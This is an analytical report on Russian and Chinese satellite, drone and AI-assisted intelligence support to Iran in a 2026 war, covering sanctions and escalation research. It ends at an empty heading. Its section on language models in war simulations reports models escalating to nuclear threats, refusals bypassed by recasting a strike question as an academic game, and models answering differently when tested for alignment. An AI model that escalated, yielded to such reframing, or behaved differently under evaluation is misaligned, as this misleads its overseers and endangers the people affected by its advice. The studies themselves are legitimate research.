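EconoTimes' *Russian Satellite Activity Near Saudi Attacks Does Not Prove Data Sharing* (2026) notes that the company had not intercepted any transfer of intelligence to Iran or its allies. Interviews provide more persuasive evidence than the satellites' orbits. Saudi officials and a senior Houthi representative told the Associated Press that Russian intelligence reached the armed groups through Iranian intermediaries, according to OAF Nation, and the Houthi representative had little reason to make his movement look dependent on Moscow. If the account is right, Iran passes on Russian data much as the Emirates allegedly passed on Chinese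 bombs, and Russia has even less say over how the last recipient uses it.

### The drones that came back from Russia

The Shahed-136 is a small Iranian drone that flies to coordinates its crew sets before launch and explodes there. Iran began shipping it to Russia across the Caspian Sea in 2022 and helped set up a large factory in Russia. The factory has built the drone in growing numbers since 2023 under an Iranian licence. Russia has since developed its own, more advanced versions. Iran denies supplying weapons that Russia used against Ukraine.

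In the 2026 war the trade reversed. Western and Ukrainian officials say Russia sent Iran parts to improve its drones and advised it on electronic warfare and the use of drones in attacks. In late March officials said Russia was also sending complete drones, apparently including upgraded Shaheds. A month after the April ceasefire, American officials told The New York Times that drone parts were still crossing the Caspian and helping Iran rebuild what it had lost.

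Western intelligence analysts believe that two "Russian-enhanced" Shaheds hit the CIA station in Riyadh on 3 March, according to a Reuters report cited by FDD's Long War Journal. This is the clearest case of these drones in use. The strike came weeks before officials first mentioned complete drones, so if the analysts are right, Iran must have had the improved drones or parts when the war began or within days. A source told Reuters at the time that nothing indicated the attackers had deliberately targeted the CIA station. It was part of the American embassy compound, a much easier target to identify.

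None of these accounts specifies the improvements. Russia has flown the drones against Ukrainian jamming and air defences for more than three years, so the most likely gain is better resistance to jamming. Licensing the design to Russia thus gave Iran a benefit that ordinary sales do not, because Russia tested it in a war on a scale Iran could not have matched and then shared what it had learned.

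Russia has also supplied parts for fibre-optic drones, according to Joja. The pilot steers such a drone through a thin glass cable that unrolls behind it, so jammers cannot block the signal. The cable limits the range to tens of kilometres at most, so the drones are of little use from Iran against Saudi bases but dangerous to ships near the coast or troops near a militia. Joja writes that Iran has already passed the technology to its allies in the region.

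The American security company Recorded Future (2026) expects these Russian-backed drones to threaten shipping and infrastructure in the region as Iran rebuilds its arsenal. Nobody quoted in these accounts mentions machine learning in anything Russia sent. Russian analysts may use recognition software on their satellite images, but that is conjecture.

### How MizarVision labels what others photograph

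Only the Chinese part of this case plausibly involves AI. MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, published labelled satellite images of American bases and maps of aircraft carriers before and during the war. It has few or no satellites of its own. *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, a Washington Post report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes the company as combining Western and Chinese data and running them through AI.

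Software of this kind marks and names objects much as Maven's does, and how well it can tell them apart depends on the sharpness of the picture. If one pixel covers half a metre, a fighter about 19 metres long is about 38 pixels long in the image. That is enough to tell it from a refuelling plane twice its length, and often to tell two kinds of fighter apart by their wings. Radars are harder to find because they are small and soldiers can hide them under nets, so the pattern of missile launchers around a radar is often a better clue. The company can then compare the number of objects with last week's and check it against the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast for safety.

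*China's high quality commercial satellites images upend the space-based intelligence balance* (Aris, 2026) describes an annotated picture of Prince Sultan Air Base that MizarVision released before an Iranian strike. The trade magazine Aviation Week confirmed that the picture showed more than a dozen American planes. A person could have drawn the labels, so the picture alone is not proof that MizarVision used AI. The company says it does, and a person in China's private defence industry who knows its platform told The Washington Post the same, so this report treats the claim as reported rather than confirmed. The Wall Street Journal could not verify the company's claims about its tracking.

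How much such a label helps an attacker depends mostly on what it marks. A carrier steaming at 30 knots is about 55 km away an hour after the picture is taken, so a map of its position is nearly useless for aiming a Shahed. A parked tanker plane may stay in place for days. Parking places have fixed coordinates that anyone can measure in advance, so the attacker mainly needs to know which are occupied.

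Some American officials and former analysts doubt the companies' claims. Jing'an Technology, another Hangzhou company, published what it called a recording of communications between two American B-2 stealth bombers, then later deleted it. MizarVision claims to have tracked the American build-up months before the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, yet the operation caught Beijing by surprise.

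### Whose pictures they were

MizarVision does not disclose where its images come from. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about reports that MizarVision may have used images from the European company Airbus. He asked for assurance that Airbus had stopped supplying images that endangered American forces. Airbus replied that the letter contained "many inaccuracies" about its operations and business relationships, and that the company complied with all sanctions and export controls.

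The Washington Post found that some of the pictures MizarVision posted appeared to come from Airbus and from Vantor, the American company formerly called Maxar. Vantor said it sells no images to Chinese entities. Planet Labs, another American company, said it had checked the wartime pictures and found none of its own, and that MizarVision was not a customer.

These statements do not necessarily conflict with the Post's finding. Satellite companies sell much of their work through resellers, and a single Airbus picture costs a few hundred dollars. A buyer in a third country can forward the file, so Vantor can truthfully say it never sold anything to a Chinese company whose website shows its images. Bombs can be re-exported in the same way, but their wreckage can be traced by serial number, and a forwarded file leaves no wreckage. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank,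 thinks MizarVision buys many of its images from the Chinese company Chang Guang, which runs the Jilin satellite constellation.

### Whether publishing is a transfer

MizarVision posted its labelled pictures on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where Iranian officers and foreign journalists could see them at the same time.

*When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) proposes judging such services by six factors: the company's connection to a state, the kind of product, whether it is tailored to a war, whether an army builds it into its operations, who has access, and what the company knows or should know about its use. MizarVision's posts come close to military intelligence on some of these factors, because the labels save an attacker work and the posts covered one side's forces while that side was fighting. Public access makes them less like military intelligence.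 Villanueva gives most weight to use by an army, and cites reporting that American intelligence believes Iranian forces identified targets from the company's images.

That factor is awkward because the same post counts as military support or journalism depending on what a reader does with it. The company's knowledge is a fairer basis. A company can't foresee how every reader will use its posts, but one that keeps posting aircraft positions after credible reports that Iran uses them does so knowingly. Villanueva also separates evidence, which documents what has happened, from intelligence, which helps an army decide what to do next. CNN's picture of the burning operations centre in Kuwait where six American soldiers died is evidence, while a count of aircraft at a base that Iran has not yet hit is mostly useful for attacking it.

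A simpler possibility is that the free posts advertise MizarVision's real product, a platform whose customers it does not name. If Iran or the Chinese army subscribes, that service would be an ordinary transfer to a specific recipient, with fresher data than the posts provide. No public evidence shows that Iran subscribes.

### The sanctions of 8 May 2026

On 8 May the State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies for satellite work, along with an Iranian arms export agency. It made all the designations under Executive Order 13949, which concerns Iran's trade in conventional weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes a different allegation against each company.

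| Company | Alleged conduct | Ground in the order | The company's public answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MizarVision (Meentropy Technology) | Published open-source images detailing American military activity | Providing Iran with services or assistance related to arms | Did not answer The Washington Post or The Wall Street Journal before the sanctions |
| The Earth Eye | Provided satellite images to Iran | The same | None known |
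| Chang Guang | Collected images of American and allied bases to support Iranian requests; earlier supplied the Houthis | Activity that contributes, or risks contributing, to the spread of arms | Denied the earlier charges; did not answer The Wall Street Journal about the war |

The Financial Times reports that The Earth Eye is the company behind TEE-01B. If the leaked documents are genuine, the Guards could task the satellite themselves, so they did not depend on an image service that could refuse a request. Chang Guang is accused of providing a more ordinary service, in which Iran requests images of a place and the company takes them.

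The case against MizarVision is unusual because the order covers those who provide something to Iran, but the fact sheet alleges only that the company published images. Washington may have unreleased evidence that the company also provided a private service. If not, it has treated publication to the world as provision to Iran, and by that reasoning a newspaper that printed a labelled picture of the same base would be in a similar position.

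In March, China's embassy in Washington spoke of the country's diplomatic efforts and called for an immediate end to the fighting, but it did not answer The Washington Post's questions about the companies. Neither Beijing nor the three companies appear to have replied publicly to the sanctions.

Such sanctions freeze a company's property in the United States, so they have little effect on a company that has none there. Chang Guang was already under American sanctions when, according to Washington, it supplied the Houthis and then Iran. Either the accusations are wrong or the earlier sanctions did not stop it. The new sanctions may have more effect on companies that need Western images, because resellers will be more careful about whom they serve.

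### State satellites and private companies

The main difference between Russian and Chinese help is who provided it. The satellites that watched American bases for Russia belong to its government and armed forces, so Moscow can end the supply with an order. It can refuse to comment, but it can't blame a company. China can, because, as Fedasiuk points out, a state can disclaim what nominally private companies do even when they act on its instructions.

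It is uncertain how far Beijing controls these companies. A state academy backed Chang Guang, and MizarVision holds a certificate required of suppliers to the Chinese army. The certificate shows that MizarVision is willing to sell to the army, but not that the army directs it. In March, two of the officials who described Russia's help to The Washington Post said that China did not seem to be aiding Iran's defence. One of CNN's sources said China wanted the war to end because it threatened Chinese oil supplies.

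The Chinese government could have been cautious even as Chinese companies helped Iran, if the companies were pursuing customers and publicity. But Beijing at least tolerated the posts. The Chinese authorities routinely have material removed from Weibo, yet MizarVision's maps of American carriers stayed up for weeks.

The only reported use of machine learning in this help is MizarVision's labels, which anyone could see. Images delivered privately, such as Russia's and those from TEE-01B, probably mattered more, because Iran could choose the area to be photographed or receive the data before anyone else.

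### Planet Labs and the American blackout

Washington also worried about images from American companies. Planet Labs, based in San Francisco, runs more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land every day. On 6 March it began delaying new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by four days. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. On 4 April it stopped the feed indefinitely, backdated to 8 March, and began releasing pictures case by case, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026).

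Planet told customers that the government had asked all satellite image companies to withhold pictures "voluntarily". Vantor also restricted access but said it had received no explicit request. The government did not need to give an order. It is the industry's main customer, and since 1992 American licences have contained a clause, known as shutter control, that allows it to make companies withhold images for national security reasons. It has never formally used the clause.

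There is no evidence that Iran used an American company's images, and Iran had other sources. It published satellite pictures of more than 100 of its own strikes, and Washington Post reporters found them genuine after comparing them with European images and older Planet images. The reporters counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment damaged or destroyed at 15 American sites, far more than the U.S. government had acknowledged. A military spokesperson disputed experts' view that the damage was extensive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

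Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, agrees that companies should not help an enemy aim but thinks delaying images by two weeks is enough to prevent that. He suspects that an indefinite blackout has more to do with preventing embarrassing discoveries. These would include the evidence that an American strike had probably hit an Iranian school. Bill Greer, a founder of the satellite charity Common Space, also warns that releasing only some pictures can mislead people who trust satellite images. The releases have been one-sided. Vantor's pictures early in the war showed mostly damage to Iranian sites, and Planet images newly released in July showed strike damage to Iran's military, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026).

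When one country's companies withhold satellite images, customers also turn to suppliers elsewhere. Xrtech, a Dubai distributor that says it has a partnership with a state-owned Chinese satellite operator, advertises images "with no export license delays". In early December 2026 American companies were still limiting pictures of the Middle East, according to NEWSru.co.il, an Israeli site summarising The New York Times. The House intelligence committee had asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry. Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the government's Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily supply pictures of the same places.

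The United States could get its own companies to restrict satellite images within weeks, though this made the public record of the war poorer. It had no such power over Chang Guang, but an army can still make old images less useful by moving its forces. "We're aware of it and ultimately we move things around," Hegseth said of the intelligence that adversaries were sending Iran.

### Why Washington chose sanctions

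American officials have not explained why they did not respond more forcefully. The obvious reason is that the satellites belong to Russia and to Chinese companies. Destroying one, or striking a ground station in either country, would risk war with a nuclear power over help that, by the administration's account, made little difference. Hegseth said in March that Russia and China were "not really a factor", and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called Russian aid insignificant. Officials may have believed this, or they may have played down the help because they did not want to respond to it.

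Washington seems to have treated Russia more leniently than China. It named Chinese companies in May, but a month later Joja was still urging Congress to make the administration punish the Russians responsible for sharing intelligence with Iran. She also notes that Russia received temporary relief from other sanctions during the war.

Israel and Ukraine used force against the delivery route. In March Israel bombed Bandar Anzali, an Iranian port on the Caspian, reportedly to disrupt Russian shipments. On 25 July Ukraine's security service said its drones had hit two cargo ships on the Caspian. Russia said one was the *Ana*, an Iranian-flagged vessel with civilian cargo, and Iran said a sailor had died. The Ukrainian service first named two other ships, then deleted the names. Ukraine's ambassador to Israel said the *Ana* was carrying drone and missile materials to Russia, but tracking data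 showed it heading for Iran.

The United States is also in an awkward position because it has done for Ukraine much of what it accuses Russia of doing for Iran. In both wars, a great power finds targets for a client to strike but stays out of the fighting itself. One official told The Washington Post about the Russians, "I think they were very happy to try to get some payback." Putin argued in 2024 that Western help with long-range strikes on Russia would put NATO at war with Russia. By that standard, Russia was at war with the United States in March 2026, but neither government has acted as if they were at war.

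This mutual tolerance has kept the United States and Russia from fighting each other directly, but it also makes it hard for the United States to object in principle to Russia supplying Iran with targets. The United States can say that Ukraine was defending itself against a Russian invasion, but Russia calls the attack on Iran an "unprovoked act of armed aggression". Both arguments are about the client's war, so neither challenges the practice of supplying targets.

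That tolerance is most likely to break down over attacks on the satellites themselves. Russian officials have warned that Western commercial satellites could become targets if they help Ukraine, Villanueva writes, and the United States has said that it would respond to an attack on them. Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘The West can’t stop me’* that Washington accused Moscow in October 2026 of deliberately moving a military satellite close to an American-registered one with links to Ukraine. If the State Department is right, Chang Guang's satellites did for Iran what American companies' satellites have done for Ukraine. An American attack on Chang Guang's Jilin-1 satellites would therefore give Russia a precedent it now lacks for attacking Western commercial satellites.

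## What research says about outside supply and escalation

American data helped Ukraine strike deeper into Russia, and Russian images probably helped Iran hit American bases, but no single war can show how it would have gone without that help. Researchers have studied this question using bargaining theory, statistics on arms imports, wargames and, more recently, simulations in which language models act as governments. Apart from the simulations, nearly all of this work is about weapons without AI.

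### How supply can start or prevent a war

Outside supply may embolden a client, but only if it improves the client's prospects, the client's leaders know that, and they have a dispute they are willing to settle by force. Pamp, Rudolph and colleagues (2018) stress the last condition in *The build-up of coercive capacities*, because conflicts arise over contested issues and not over weapons. Dependence may also hold a client back. Kinsella (1998), in *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, hypothesised that arms shipments make a state more confrontational while reliance on the supplier restrains it, since the supplier might stop deliveries in a crisis.

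Supply may also deter the client's rival, provided the rival knows about the technology, believes it works and can accept the new balance of power. A rival that can't accept it may attack before the equipment arrives.

Supplying arms draws the supplier into a client's conflict, which researchers call entrapment, only if the rival blames the supplier and thinks it worth hitting back, or if the client's defeat would harm the supplier so much that it steps in. Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper (2016), in *To arm or to ally?*, argue that arms carry less of this risk than a defence treaty, because a supplier can adjust what it sends. In 2015, US treaty allies received 2 per cent of US foreign military financing, while five states without a treaty received over 90 per cent. Offensive weapons are riskier than defensive ones, because the rival may hold the supplier responsible for the attacks they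 make possible, as Russia threatened to do over Western missiles in Ukraine.

Remote and deniable means may let both sides respond mildly. If an incident kills nobody and the public hardly hears of it, leaders who want to avoid a larger war can let it pass. The same features also make it easier to start an incident.

### A bargaining example

Suppose a client and its rival dispute something worth 100. Without outside supply, the client has a 0.4 chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost it 30. Supply raises the chance to 0.6 and lowers the cost to 20. Fighting would cost the rival 30 either way.

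| | Without supply | With supply |
|---|---|---|
| What war is worth to the client | 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10 | 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 |
| What war is worth to the rival | 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30 | 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10 |
| Shares for the client that both prefer to war | 10 to 70 | 40 to 90 |

A rival that doesn't know about the supply thinks war is worth 10 to the client. It offers 25, thinking this generous, but the client refuses because it expects 40 from fighting. The rival ends up with 10 on average from the war, although it could have kept almost 60 by offering slightly more than 40.

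If the rival knows about the supply, it makes that higher offer and there is no war. The supply still gets the client 15 more than the first offer. The war in this example therefore happens because the rival doesn't know about the supply, and emboldening alone wouldn't cause it.

The client has little reason to end the rival's ignorance. It gets about 40 whether it fights or settles, and nearly all the benefit of openness goes to the rival. Disclosure can also hurt the client, because a rival that learns how the client finds its radars can hide them. A bare announcement would not convince the rival, since a client with no supply would say the same thing to get 40 instead of 25. The supplier may want secrecy too. *The logic of secret alliances* (2025) points out that an alliance adds to its members' strength and reveals which states are on the same side. A supplier that wants to keep trading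 with the rival may prefer to hide which side it is on.

Suppose a rival suspects that the client has secret supply but is not sure. Offering 25 leaves the rival with 75 if the client has no supply and 10 if it does, while offering 40 leaves it with 60 either way. The low offer is better on average if the rival thinks the chance of secret supply is below about 23 per cent. India made a similar mistake in May 2025 when it underestimated the range of Pakistan's Chinese missile, though India knew who had supplied the missile and misjudged its performance.

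Openness can also lead to war if the rival learns of the supply before it takes effect. Fighting now is worth 30 to the rival. It will wait if it expects to settle later for 60, but if it expects the strengthened client to dictate terms, it could end up with as little as 10 and does better to attack now. The client could promise never to demand more than 70, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

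The client's incentive to fight also depends on the form of the transfer. A client that relies on a data feed that may stop next month has a reason to fight while the feed lasts, because its value of fighting would fall from 40 back to 10 if the feed stopped. Weapons that the client owns don't create this deadline.

In the table, the client's higher chance of winning moves the range of acceptable deals in its favour, while the lower cost of fighting narrows that range from 60 points to 50. Technology that lowers the cost of fighting leaves less room for a settlement, even when everyone knows about it.

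The example assumes that the supplier makes no decisions, the rival has no supplier of its own, and the two sides bargain only once. It leaves out that leaders may suffer less from a war than their countries do, and that some prizes, such as a holy site, are hard to divide. It is also about how a war starts, and explains very little about whether the war spreads.

### Arms imports and civil wars

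Governments buy weapons when they expect trouble, so a correlation between arms imports and war is weak evidence that the imports cause war. To address this, Pamp and colleagues started with purchases of ships, air defences, anti-submarine weapons and satellites, which are rarely useful against rebels. Governments that buy these for other reasons also tend to buy aircraft, armour and artillery. The researchers used the first group to predict imports of the second, then tested whether the predicted imports were followed by new civil conflicts with at least 25 deaths in a year. Their data covered 137 countries from 1949 to 2013.

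Pamp and colleagues found that in a high-risk country, going from no arms imports to the largest in the sample raised the yearly probability of a new conflict from 59 to 80 per cent. In a low-risk country, such as Denmark, it rose from 0.09 to 0.6 per cent. They conclude that arms do not cause civil wars by themselves but make them more likely where other conditions already favour them.

The contrast between the two kinds of country is less certain than it looks. The model has no term that lets the effect of arms differ between them. It fits a single S-shaped curve, flat near zero and steep in the middle, so a larger effect in risky countries is partly built in. In relative terms, the risk rose more than sixfold in the safe country and by about a third in the risky one. The method also assumes that buying ships has no other connection with civil war. But Pamp and colleagues list corruption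 and military greed among the reasons for such purchases, and a corrupt government may provoke a rebellion whatever it buys. They checked for a separate link between these purchases and new conflicts and found none, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

Balestra and Caruso (2026), in *Arms Import and Civil Conflict Onset*, compared each of 46 African countries with itself from 1960 to 2022. In a year when deliveries were nearly three times as large, the chance of a new conflict was about 1.3 percentage points higher, against an average of 3.2 per cent a year. If governments had been stocking up for a war they saw coming, later deliveries might have predicted earlier conflicts, but they did not. Balestra and Caruso say their results do not prove causation. They abandoned an approach like that of Pamp and colleagues because the instruments they tried were too weak. *Weapons and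 war*, which uses the exporters' own involvement in conflicts to isolate changes in supply, also finds that arms imports in Africa increase internal conflict, deaths and the number of refugees.

Other studies find that arms supplies reduce conflict. He and Mei (2024), in *Can arms breed peace?*, used shifts in the political make-up of the US Congress to estimate the effect of American arms in 135 countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. They found that the arms reduced civil war, partly, they argue, through deterrence. He, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Open or Cease the Fire*, report the same for Chinese arms, using changes in the exchange rate. But Magesan and Swee (2018), in *Out of the ashes, into the fire*, studied American weapons in 191 countries and found less political repression but more new civil wars. For small arms, *Arming for conflict, arming for peace?* finds either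 no effect or a lower risk of conflict in 146 countries.

The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. Magesan and Swee measured the *onset* of civil war, while He and Mei measured its *incidence*, which includes every year in which a war is going on. If weapons caused more wars but helped governments win them sooner, both results could be right. If that doesn't explain the difference, the choice of instrumental variable probably matters most, because each one captures purchases made for a different reason.

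All these studies concern governments and rebels within one country, and those that measure the onset of conflict don't cover supply during a war, which is when Ukraine, Israel and the Rapid Support Forces received most of theirs. *The Effects of External Procurement of Military Capabilities on Armed Conflict Risk*, by Atehortua Cardona, Thurner and Mehrl, examined wars between states, using arms transfers from the years between the two world wars. It found that arming was not itself a significant cause of conflict. Sharing a supplier could calm relations between two states, while having separate suppliers that felt threatened by each other could worsen them. India and Pakistan, which buy from largely different countries, resemble the second pattern, but the study's evidence is about 90 years old.

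### Wargames about lost drones

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the absence of a pilot explains such differences. He randomly assigned 28 people with American military experience to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. In the scenario, four teams had lost a drone and three had lost a plane with its crew of four.

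None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three crewed-aircraft teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were always going to recommend a strike, the chance of this exact split would be one in 35. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, while one officer in a crewed-aircraft team said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams still proposed fighter escorts, sanctions or a show of force, because they feared that inaction would invite more attacks.

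In the games, the loss of the crewed aircraft killed four people, so the results can't show whether players were reacting to the presence of a crew or to the deaths. A follow-up survey of 158 American officers separated the two. The officers preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Both samples were American, and the opponent in the games followed a script and never retaliated.

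In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. The net effect on the risk of war depends on the size of each change. If drones tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance that any one of them led to war, the overall risk would rise by half.

His experiment also covers only the loss of a machine, not drone attacks that kill people, and most of the drone attacks in Sudan and on American bases were meant to do damage. The finding may extend to suppliers, though this is an inference. A satellite has no crew, so a state that wants to punish its owner has nobody within easy reach, whereas the Chinese engineers at a Pakistani air base were as exposed as any pilot.

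### Who buys armed drones

Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that another 18 countries obtained them by 2019, 11 of which bought from China, while the United States exported them to just one country. *The Sky's the Limit* (Takshashila Institution, 2025) lists China's main drone customers as Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, of which only Pakistan is otherwise a major buyer of Chinese arms. China therefore seems to have sold drones to states that get most of their weapons elsewhere, and American reluctance to export did not keep those states from getting them.

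These counts show which countries have drones but don't measure how drones affect the risk of war. In *Who's prone to drone?* (2022), which follows countries from 1994 to 2019, Horowitz and colleagues find that security threats such as terrorism are among the reasons countries acquire drones. Buyers would therefore be more likely than other countries to fight even if the drones made no difference.

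### From aircraft to software

The import studies cover aircraft, tanks, artillery and missiles, and the wargames used a Predator drone flown remotely by a person, so applying the results to AI-enabled supply requires several assumptions.

A rival can see when a client receives aircraft, because they appear on runways and in the public arms register that most of these studies use. Cloud services and intelligence feeds appear in neither place, so they should deter less well, and the hidden-supply war in the bargaining example should be more likely. The statistics also miss these transfers entirely.

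Another assumption is that the supply improves the client's chances of winning. Faster targeting is not necessarily more accurate, and a client may believe a supplier's advertising. Suppose the client in the example thinks its chance of winning is 0.6 when it is really 0.45. War is then actually worth 25 to it, the same as the rival's offer, so it gains nothing by fighting. Openness would not help, because the client itself is mistaken.

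The wargame result applies to AI targeting only if people react to a machine's decision as they do to the loss of a machine, which Lin-Greenberg's games did not test. Leaders might forgive a strike they believe was a software error, or they might doubt the excuse.

### Language models in simulated crises

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts simulations by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which a language model played a government and chose its moves, while another model described the consequences of each move. The researchers tested five models in the government role, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all five tended to escalate at the start. Peaceful moves were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons.

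*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, in simulated nuclear crises. All of them made nuclear threats, but they used tactical nuclear weapons less often than they threatened to, and all-out nuclear war was rare. Both times GPT-5.2 ended up in one, it had chosen a lower level of escalation, which a rule that adds random escalation then raised to all-out war. No model made even a symbolic concession when it was losing. The paper suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give way, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

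The wording of the question also matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same history of a dispute and asks only for the last move, so any difference in their choices comes from the wording of the prompt. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. The setting is extreme because only one side has nuclear weapons, and using them wins the game without retaliation.

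These results bear only loosely on the clients described so far, because the AI in their systems mostly marks objects or translates calls and does not choose between war and a concession. The results matter more if a client asks a supplied language model what to do next. Its officers would probably write in Ukrainian, Arabic or Urdu, while the supplier may have tested the model mainly in English. Officers could also easily get around a safeguard by accident if it depends on recognising a direct question about a strike. If models answer differently under test, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) states, a supplier's checks before delivery could mislead it.

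It is also unclear whether models escalate more than people. Human players escalate too, and *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that few studies systematically compare the two in realistic crises. That paper uses exercises designed for training people, while *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models' moves with a record of real crises from 1945 to 2015. Both methods are better measures than counting how often a model launches an attack.

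A client's commanders can ignore a model's advice, or rely on it when they have three minutes to decide, so how they would use it is a separate question. Lin-Greenberg's method would suit that question well. Researchers could give half the teams of officers a supplied model, tell some of those teams that the supplier might switch it off the next day, and compare how many recommend a strike.

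## Who is legally responsible when a client misuses supplied technology

An army that bombs a house full of civilians is responsible for the strike, even if a foreign company's software ranked the house as a target or a foreign satellite photographed it. The supplier did not fire, so a claim against it needs a separate rule that makes the help itself unlawful. International law has several such rules for governments, but companies are mostly subject to national law, which gives victims far more recourse in some countries than in others.

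### Aid, knowledge and intent under Article 16

The most general rule is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, treated Article 16 as customary law, so it binds every state, including the United States, China and Russia.

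Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, a state that aids another state's unlawful act is responsible for that aid if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be unlawful if the aiding state committed it. The client must have committed the act. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, a Dutch organisation that works on reparations for war victims, the Commission's commentary requires the aid to have contributed significantly to the act, but not to have been essential. A supplier therefore can't avoid responsibility by showing that the client would have found the target anyway.

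The commentary also requires the supplier to intend the unlawful act, although the text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge. The difference matters because suppliers rarely want their clients to commit war crimes. A government may sell weapons to support an ally or keep a factory open, and regret the civilian deaths. If knowledge is enough, that government becomes responsible once it knows how the client uses the weapons, but if intent means purpose, it almost never does. Moynihan (2016), writing for the British think tank Chatham House, calls the required degree of knowledge or intent a "difficult issue". A middle reading infers intent when the supplier was practically certain of the misuse and delivered anyway. Governments with powerful allies have reason to prefer the reading that requires purpose. Nolte and Aust, two German legal scholars, mention the political dilemmas that such cases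 have created for close American allies in the EU and for Canada.

Courts that try individuals have also disagreed about whether suppliers must specifically direct their aid at crimes to be guilty of aiding them. In 2013 appeals judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who had supplied Bosnian Serb forces, because he had not specifically directed his aid at their crimes. Within a year another appeals panel at the tribunal rejected that requirement. Meanwhile the court for Sierra Leone upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, who had helped rebels there while knowing about their crimes.

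Article 16 concerns help from one state to another, so it does not plainly cover help to an armed group such as Sudan's Rapid Support Forces. Just Security, an American law site, has examined whether it could apply to such groups, which matters to any government that works with local partner forces. A claimant could instead argue that the group's acts count as the supplier's own, but the test is very strict. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States was not responsible for the crimes of the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua, even if it had financed, trained and equipped them and selected their targets, because it did not have effective control of the operations in which the crimes were committed. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own conduct, including arming the Contras.

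In March 2025, Sudan sued the United Arab Emirates at the International Court of Justice under the Genocide Convention for arming the Rapid Support Forces. Two months later the court removed the case from its list without examining the evidence, because the Emirates had never accepted its jurisdiction over disputes under that treaty. The arms embargo on Darfur still applies, but there is no court to enforce it.

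### How far "ensure respect" reaches

In Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, states promise "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. The United States favours a narrow reading, under which a state must control only its own forces and others who act for it. The International Committee of the Red Cross reads the article more broadly, so that states must also use their influence on other countries at war. The International Court of Justice leaned towards the broader reading in 2004, when it advised that all parties must ensure Israel's compliance in the occupied Palestinian territory.

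On the broad reading, a state must do what it reasonably can, so its duty grows with its influence. A supplier that can end a data feed in a minute has more power to stop abuse than one that sold a drone last year, and it bears more responsibility if it leaves the feed on. The duty to prevent genocide also depends on influence. In 2007 the ICJ found that Serbia had not been complicit in the massacre at Srebrenica but had failed to prevent it, because it had influence over the Bosnian Serbs and did not use it. That duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, and this is much easier to prove than intent.

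### What the Arms Trade Treaty covers

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 contains more specific tests, which the English Court of Appeal set out in *Al-Haq v SSBT* (2025), a case about parts for fighter jets. Article 6 forbids a transfer if the exporter knows, when authorising it, that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Where Article 6 does not apply, Article 7 requires the exporter to assess the risk of serious violations and to refuse the transfer if it finds an "overriding" risk, a term the treaty does not define.

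China is the only one of the three great powers that is a party to the Arms Trade Treaty. The United States signed it in 2013 but told the UN in 2019 that it would not join, and Russia never signed.

The treaty covers eight categories of arms, from battle tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition and parts shipped in a form that lets the buyer assemble a weapon. Its definition of combat aircraft does not require a pilot, so it includes the armed Chinese drones in Sudan. The treaty also covers the guided bomb and the howitzer. It does not cover camera networks, target-ranking software, cloud storage or satellite pictures, so a state does not break it by supplying them, even to help a buyer choose bombing targets. A party may put such things on its own control list, but it doesn't have to.

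The timing of the tests also suits a shipment of shells better than a continuing service. The exporter assesses the risk when it authorises the sale, and if it later learns of greater risk, the treaty only encourages it to reassess. A supplier of software or data decides every day whether to keep supplying it.

### An invented target-ranking service

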